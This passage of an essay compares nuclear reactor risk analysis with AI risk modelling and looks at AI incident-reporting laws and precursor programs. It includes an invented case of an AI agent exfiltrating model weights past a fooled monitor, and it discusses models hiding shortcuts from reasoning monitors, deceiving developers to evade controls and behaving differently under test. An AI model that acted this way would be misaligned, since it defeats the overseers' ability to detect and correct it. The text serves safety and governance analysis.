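Other researchers have chosen different quantities to estimate. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks. They looked for steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps take. For biological weapons, Righetti and Halstead estimated how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become under stated conditions. One condition was that AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Such an estimate can be useful before anyone knows whether the condition holds, because it shows which experiment would be worth running.

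### From an estimate to a limit

AI developers have published thresholds at which they would add safeguards or hold back a model. Most of these thresholds describe the model's abilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects those for cyberattacks. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with little skill. Magic, a smaller company, was more specific. One of its conditions was that the model make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Neither threshold includes a probability of harm, so nobody can tell how much risk remains below it.

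Jackson and colleagues propose setting thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which affect which and a table of probabilities for each. When there is new evidence about one quantity, the probabilities of the others are updated using Bayes' rule. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money, but they do not propose a definitive threshold.

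A small invented example shows how such a network could trigger a decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can run convincing phishing campaigns by itself. If it can, the chance that yearly losses pass some agreed limit is 30%; if it cannot, the chance is 2%. The overall chance is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6%

Now the model passes a test that 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones would pass. The chance that it is capable rises to

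(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

and the chance of passing the loss limit rises to 21%. If regulators had agreed to act at 10%, they would now act.

But the result depends heavily on the 30%, which the test did not measure. If the true figure were 10%, the chance after the test would be only 7.5%, and regulators would do nothing. Better tests of AI models cannot establish the true figure, because it concerns criminals, victims and defenses.

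The probability tables in a Bayesian network also grow quickly. A yes-or-no quantity that depends on three others needs a table with 2^3 = 8 rows, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) doubt that decisions should rest on probabilities alone. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine estimates of risk with fixed guarantees against outcomes that society will not accept. The NRC, for example, requires a plant to survive every design-basis accident and uses PRA for much of the rest. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI. In one arrangement they describe, developers would calculate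 the risks, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

The fixed guarantees are the harder half to provide for AI. A reactor designer can show from physics that a building will withstand a given pressure, but AI developers cannot work out from a trained model how it will behave in a new situation, because they train it instead of designing each part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe.

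### Forecasting answers that a test never produced

It has become easier to measure how often an AI model will give a dangerous answer, which is one input to these risk models. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 questions and gets no dangerous answer. By the 3/T rule, the rate is probably below three in 1,000, which would still allow up to 3,000 dangerous answers to a million questions.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each question's chance of producing a dangerous answer. This chance may be tiny, but it is seldom exactly zero, and it differs greatly between questions. The researchers found that the highest chance in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows. They fitted this trend to the riskiest questions in a small sample and extended it to samples up to 1,000 times as large. For dangerous instructions, 86% of their forecasts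 of the highest chance were within a factor of ten of the true value.

These researchers could check their extrapolation by asking more questions, whereas Rasmussen's team would have had to wait for more core melts. But the forecast holds only if later questions resemble the test questions, and attackers' questions may not. A dangerous answer is also only one step toward harm, so the method can supply a failure rate for one branch of an event tree, but analysts would still have to estimate probabilities for the rest.

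### What the modelers disagree about

Jackson and colleagues also held a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk models and published its conclusions in 2026. The participants had not agreed on a basic structure for the models. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks all had supporters, and two teams that model the same danger differently may get results that are hard to compare. Adding detail does not necessarily help, because every added factor needs data, and where data are poor the extra detail may only make the result look more exact.

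Most current models also assume that their factors are independent, which is rarely justified, according to the workshop paper. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Few teams try to estimate these links because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from ten with five factors to 45 with ten.

In the ransomware example, the researchers tried to account for dependence between steps by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the step before it had worked. If the experts answered that question correctly, multiplying is reasonable. If they instead gave the chance of each step regardless of the others, the chance that all nine work could be as high as 50%, the figure for the hardest step. That is nearly eight times the calculated 6.4%. Assuming independence makes disaster look too rare for both reactors and attacks,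 because a shared cause makes a reactor's safeguards fail together and an attacker's steps succeed together.

Participants also disagreed about whom to ask for estimates. Few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well. Skilled general forecasters might do as well as these experts on some questions, but perhaps not on highly technical ones. Language models are cheap and always available, but using them is circular, because they are the same kind of system as those being assessed. A more capable model might even slant its answers. Officials may also distrust a language model's estimate even when it is accurate.

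Validation is the deepest problem, since the catastrophes being modeled have not happened. The workshop paper suggests checking parts of a model instead. In one kind of trial, researchers compare how well novices with and without access to an AI system do on a hacking task. They could then check the result against the experts' prediction for that step. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the answer, though a stable answer may still be wrong.

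The participants came closest to agreement on the idea that the field should keep several models, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different estimates of the damage but rank the same safeguard as the one that would prevent the most, and that may be enough to set priorities. But a shared result is weaker evidence if the teams that built the models relied on the same test scores and asked the same experts.

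### How developers judge the risk

Developers mostly judge a model's danger by its capabilities. They test whether it has reached one of their thresholds and add safeguards if it has. Murray and colleagues object that this procedure does not measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

A model below the thresholds may be safe only because its abilities are limited, so its safety is little evidence that its successors will be safe. Similarly, the core at Davis-Besse survived in 1977 because the reactor was running at 9% of full power, which was no evidence that the plant would be safe at 100%.

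Some developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind according to Murray and colleagues, have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. A safety case need not contain probabilities, but adding them shows how certain each claim must be. If the argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all ten are true is 0.99^10, or about 90%. That leaves about a 10% chance that at least one claim is false. The system could still be safe if a claim is false, so this is not the chance of a catastrophe, but it is too much doubt to support a claim that the risk is tiny. Murray and colleagues suggest using the results of risk models as evidence in safety cases.

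### Closer to 1975 or to the 1950s?

The ransomware baseline comes closest to the Reactor Safety Study. It breaks an event into steps, takes numbers from records where possible, and gives a range for each. Its result can also be compared with real ransom payments, whereas Rasmussen's team had no core melts to compare theirs with.

The part of the calculation that involves AI relies on expert judgment, much like the 1957 survey of specialists for WASH-740. Rasmussen's team could use failure rates from coal-fired power stations because a pump does much the same job there. An AI's score on 40 hacking problems is a much poorer guide to how many more companies criminals will rob. But the modern experts gave reasons and ranges for each factor, so critics can dispute a particular estimate, which they couldn't do with the odds given without explanation in 1957.

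Wisakanto's bands also depend mostly on judgment, though the reasoning is better recorded. The Bayesian networks are more like General Electric's 1953 memorandum, which described a sensible way to combine probabilities that the company did not have. The forecasts of rare answers resemble the component data used in the fault trees, and they have passed a more direct test.

None of these attempts has repeated the mistake behind the 1960s figure of 10^-16, partly because none of them multiplies the miss rates of several AI safeguards. Analysts who add safeguards to the ransomware model will be tempted to multiply the safeguards' miss rates.

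There is no equivalent of the 1975 reactor study for loss of control of AI. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but their worked example is about cyberattacks, where crimes committed without AI provide a baseline. There is no such baseline for an AI system that escapes human control.

The developers' thresholds are closest to the AEC's judgments about which accidents were credible. In both cases, people decide which dangers need safeguards without calculating how likely those dangers are.

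## Could AI incidents be used as reactor near misses are?

The NRC's precursor program calculates how close each reactor incident came to core damage. A similar program for AI could start before any catastrophe happens. It would need reports of events that hurt nobody, a risk model to place them in, and a measure of how much people use AI systems. Sattison adds that a recognized authority should own such a program, and that it must overcome companies' reasons for not reporting, such as trade secrets and fear of repercussions.

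Take an invented case. A developer uses an AI agent to maintain its computers. While looking for spare storage, the agent starts copying the weights of the developer's newest model to a server outside the company, though nobody told it to. (The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Three safeguards should prevent this:

- The permissions on the agent's account should keep it away from the weights, but somebody has set them wrongly.
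- A second AI model, which monitors the agent, takes the transfer for a routine backup.
- A limit on outgoing traffic, which involves no AI, cuts the transfer off.

Nobody is hurt and no usable copy leaves the company. If an American reactor lost two of its three safeguards, its owner would have to report it to the NRC.

### Would anyone have to report it?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, who must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

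- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

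Only the last kind can be a near miss. The invented incident might qualify if the agent had disguised the transfer as a backup, but somebody would still have to judge that the catastrophic risk was materially higher. If the agent merely used permissions it should not have had, the developer would have nothing to report.

The same four kinds appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's final law allows much less time than California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out:

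| Rules | Apply from | Deadline | What counts without any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Deceiving the developer to get around controls |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days | Serious security breaches, including the escape of a model's weights |

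California and New York both began with broader definitions. California lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's legislature first passed a version that covered the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The wrong permissions and the fooled monitor might well have met that version's test.

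The first reactor study would have found almost no precursors if plants had reported only events that hurt someone. A narrow definition does spare officials many trivial reports, but the study was able to find precursors even though it kept fewer than one in 100 of the reports it screened.

The European rules come closer to covering near misses. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious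 harm. The code counts unauthorized access to weights in secure storage as exfiltration, so the invented incident might be reportable even though the transfer failed.

The code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. However, it mentions near-miss data only as something to include in a serious incident report, so a developer with 50 near misses and no serious incident would have no report to put them in.

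A report's usefulness also depends on how detailed it is. Precursor analysts underrated the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse because the plant's report included too little about what the operators had done. The European code calls for the chain of events, the root cause and any safeguards that failed, which is most of what an analyst needs to draw an event tree. The three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

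Outside analysts will see even less. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They will publish only anonymized totals and summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The NRC, by contrast, publishes every precursor it identifies.

### What reaches the public databases

Anyone without access to the confidential reports has to rely on public databases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes several, including the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and a news monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Wei and Heim consider such databases a good first step, but the entries often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than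 from the companies that know what happened.

An event enters these databases only if somebody outside the company notices it, and people notice harm far more often than near misses. Suppose a safeguard stops 1,000 harmful actions in a year and misses ten, a failure rate of about 1%. If the press reports eight of the ten misses but only ten of the 1,000 successes, the database will contain 18 events, and the safeguard will seem to fail 44% of the time. In this example, selective reporting makes AI look more dangerous than it is. It can also make AI look safer, since nobody outside the company would have heard about the copied weights.

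Incident reporting can be much more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which draws on one main reporting system and at least ten others. Information about AI incidents is also likely to be scattered. If a customer had been running the agent, the customer would have known what it did and the developer would have known how the model worked, so neither could have drawn the whole event tree alone.

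### How close did the invented incident come to catastrophe?

Suppose an analyst obtains a full report and treats it as the NRC would, with an allowance for the chance that staff would have noticed the transfer and stopped it. Let the catastrophe be an AI system that nobody can correct or shut down:

| Step | Probability | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions fail | 1 | It happened |
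| Monitoring model fails | 1 | It happened |
| Traffic limit fails | 0.01 | 30 failures in 3,000 tests |
| Staff fail to stop the transfer in time | 0.3 | 9 failures in 30 drills |
| Nobody can shut down the escaped model | 0.001 | A guess |

The conditional probability of catastrophe is

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 3 × 10^-6

or about one in 330,000. For a reactor, that would be just enough to count as a precursor.

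The tests and drills are invented here, but a developer could carry them out. The last number is different, because no model has ever escaped in this way and nobody knows what a very capable one would do. Someone could defend anything from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The analyst also has to guess how often whatever defeated the first two safeguards would defeat the third as well. With a beta factor of 0.1, the traffic limit's failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.109. The result moves as follows:

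| What changes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Traffic limit fails 0.7% to 1.4% of the time (95% range from the tests) | 2.1 × 10^-6 to 4.2 × 10^-6 |
| Staff fail 15% to 49% of the time (95% range from the drills) | 1.5 × 10^-6 to 4.9 × 10^-6 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 3.3 × 10^-5 |
| Last step between 10^-5 and 0.1 | 3 × 10^-8 to 3 × 10^-4 |
| Everything at its lowest or highest | 1 × 10^-8 to 5.5 × 10^-3 |

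Most of the 500,000-fold range comes from the two guesses, and the measured numbers contribute little. The range is so wide that, by the NRC's thresholds, the same incident could be too minor to list or serious enough to report to Congress.

The developer could replace one of the guesses with a measurement. It could rerun the incident thousands of times on a sealed copy of its systems, with the first two safeguards broken in the same way, and count how often the traffic limit failed. Nobody could rerun the fire at Browns Ferry like this. The measurement would be misleading, though, if the agent recognized the copy as a test and behaved differently.

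No experiment can safely measure the last number, but the analyst could leave it out. The reactor program estimates the probability of core damage and does not estimate how many people would die. If the AI program stopped at the model's escape, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, with extremes of 0.001 and 0.055. That 50-fold range is narrower than the 120-fold gap between the two estimates for Browns Ferry.

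An escape is a less satisfactory end state for the analysis than core damage, because an AI catastrophe could happen without the weights being copied, while a reactor can hardly cause a public catastrophe without damaging its core. A program would need several end states, including some for misuse, and could still miss a catastrophe that involved none of them.

### Forty incidents out of how many uses?

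A conditional probability describes how serious one incident was. To estimate a frequency, analysts also need a measure of total use over the period when the incidents occurred, such as reactor-years for nuclear plants.

A rise in incidents does not show whether AI agents became safer or more dangerous unless the number of tasks they performed is also known. Suppose a developer's agents caused 10 incidents in one year and 40 in the next. If they performed 1 million tasks in the first year and 10 million in the second, the rate fell from 10 incidents per million tasks to 4. If they performed only 2 million in the second year, the rate doubled to 20. The incident reports that the three states require do not include a count of uses.

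Even the number of tasks is a crude measure, because correcting a letter counts the same as changing a power grid's software. To work out how often a safeguard fails, analysts need to know how often it was called on. Cottrell and colleagues had to estimate this number for backup feedwater pumps. An AI developer that kept logs could count it directly, so this part of the calculation may be easier for AI than for reactors. But the developer would have to share figures that competitors would like to see.

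### When fewer reports do not mean fewer incidents

A count also misleads if incidents become harder to see. Suppose a developer monitors a model by reading its written reasoning, then trains it with a penalty for every shortcut it writes about there. The model may stop taking shortcuts, or it may only stop writing about them. If it takes 100 shortcuts both before and after the training, but writes about 80 of them before and 20 after, the monitor's count falls by 75% although the model behaves no better.

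The same thing could corrupt a precursor program. The obvious response to an incident is to train the next model not to repeat it. If the monitor that caught the incident also supplies the penalties in training, the model may learn to hide the behavior from the monitor instead of stopping it. The program would then record fewer incidents while the danger stayed the same or grew.

Developers have their own reasons to leave incidents out, since a report may lead to bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter rules. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems can aim to learn from incidents or to hold companies responsible for them, but rarely do both well, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer information. The FAA therefore runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers. AI developers and their employees could have a similar channel for near misses, separate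 from the legal duty to report harm.

Existing rules make reporting somewhat less risky. The states keep the reports confidential, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The penalties for not reporting are modest. California's lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill.

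The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so a developer that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to report.

Comparing two sources can help estimate how many incidents went unrecorded. Suppose automatic monitoring finds 60 incidents, employees report 50, and 30 are on both lists. Monitoring caught 30 of the employees' 50, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 60 imply a true total of about 100. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 were missed by both. This assumes that the two sources miss incidents independently. If both tend to miss the best-hidden ones, the true total is higher.

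### Who can look inside?

Reactor owners report incidents reliably partly because the NRC's resident inspectors would notice if they did not. The NRC can penalize an owner for what the inspectors find.

California's law does not provide for such inspectors. Large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum for that involvement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

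Outsiders with access could also find weaknesses that no incident has exposed yet. For example, they might discover that a developer has not been monitoring some of its training runs, much as a test might find a reactor's backup equipment broken before it is needed. To estimate the added risk, a precursor analyst would ask how long the gap had lasted and how often a model did something dangerous in such runs. The developer could find the length of the gap in its records, but the frequency would be harder to estimate because nobody was monitoring the runs.

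From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year and forbid them from making payment depend on the result. The audits cover the developer's published safety framework and risk assessments, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section of the law. Because the framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents, auditors can check that procedure, but the law does not require them to search for incidents the developer failed to report.

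The developer also keeps some control over what others learn. The Illinois General Assembly's act requires it to publish the auditors' report but lets it redact the report first, for example to protect trade secrets. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. It can also restrict copying and note-taking during the audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditors, who can report a failure but cannot impose penalties.

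### Finding weak safeguards without a total

The 500,000-fold range is a good reason not to publish a probability of catastrophe for the invented incident. The incident is still worth studying, because the developer has learned that its permissions were wrong, that its monitor mistook copied weights for a backup, and that a single safeguard kept the agent from escaping. Apolitical's *Learning before harm* argues similarly that when a government agency catches an error in time, the error still reveals a weakness, which could recur when the final barrier fails.

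Analysts can also compare incidents without knowing how likely an escaped model is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that in a second incident all three safeguards fail and an employee happens to stop the transfer. The probability of an escape was then 0.3, compared with 0.003 in the first incident, so an escape was 100 times more likely. The same ratio holds for the probability of a catastrophe if the two models would be equally dangerous outside the company, because the unknown probability multiplies both figures and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if one model is much more capable than the other.

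A few incidents can refute a claim about safety. Suppose a developer says that its permissions and its monitor each miss 1% of harmful actions and fail independently, so that both miss one action in 10,000. In 1,000 harmful actions, the chance that both miss the same action at least once is about 10%, so one joint failure would not be very surprising. The chance of two or more joint failures is about 0.5%, so a second would be strong evidence that the two safeguards share a weakness. Jackson and colleagues count observed incidents among the evidence that can update a risk model, and this kind of update doesn't require guessing about catastrophe.

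An absence of near misses is much weaker evidence of safety than near misses are of danger. Near misses at Japan's reactors gave little warning of the 2011 tsunami, and a new AI model may fail in ways that incidents with earlier models did not suggest. A model that concealed its behavior well enough would leave no near misses to analyze. Developers can partly check for this by staging harmful actions without telling the people who run the monitoring, then counting how many appear in the reports.
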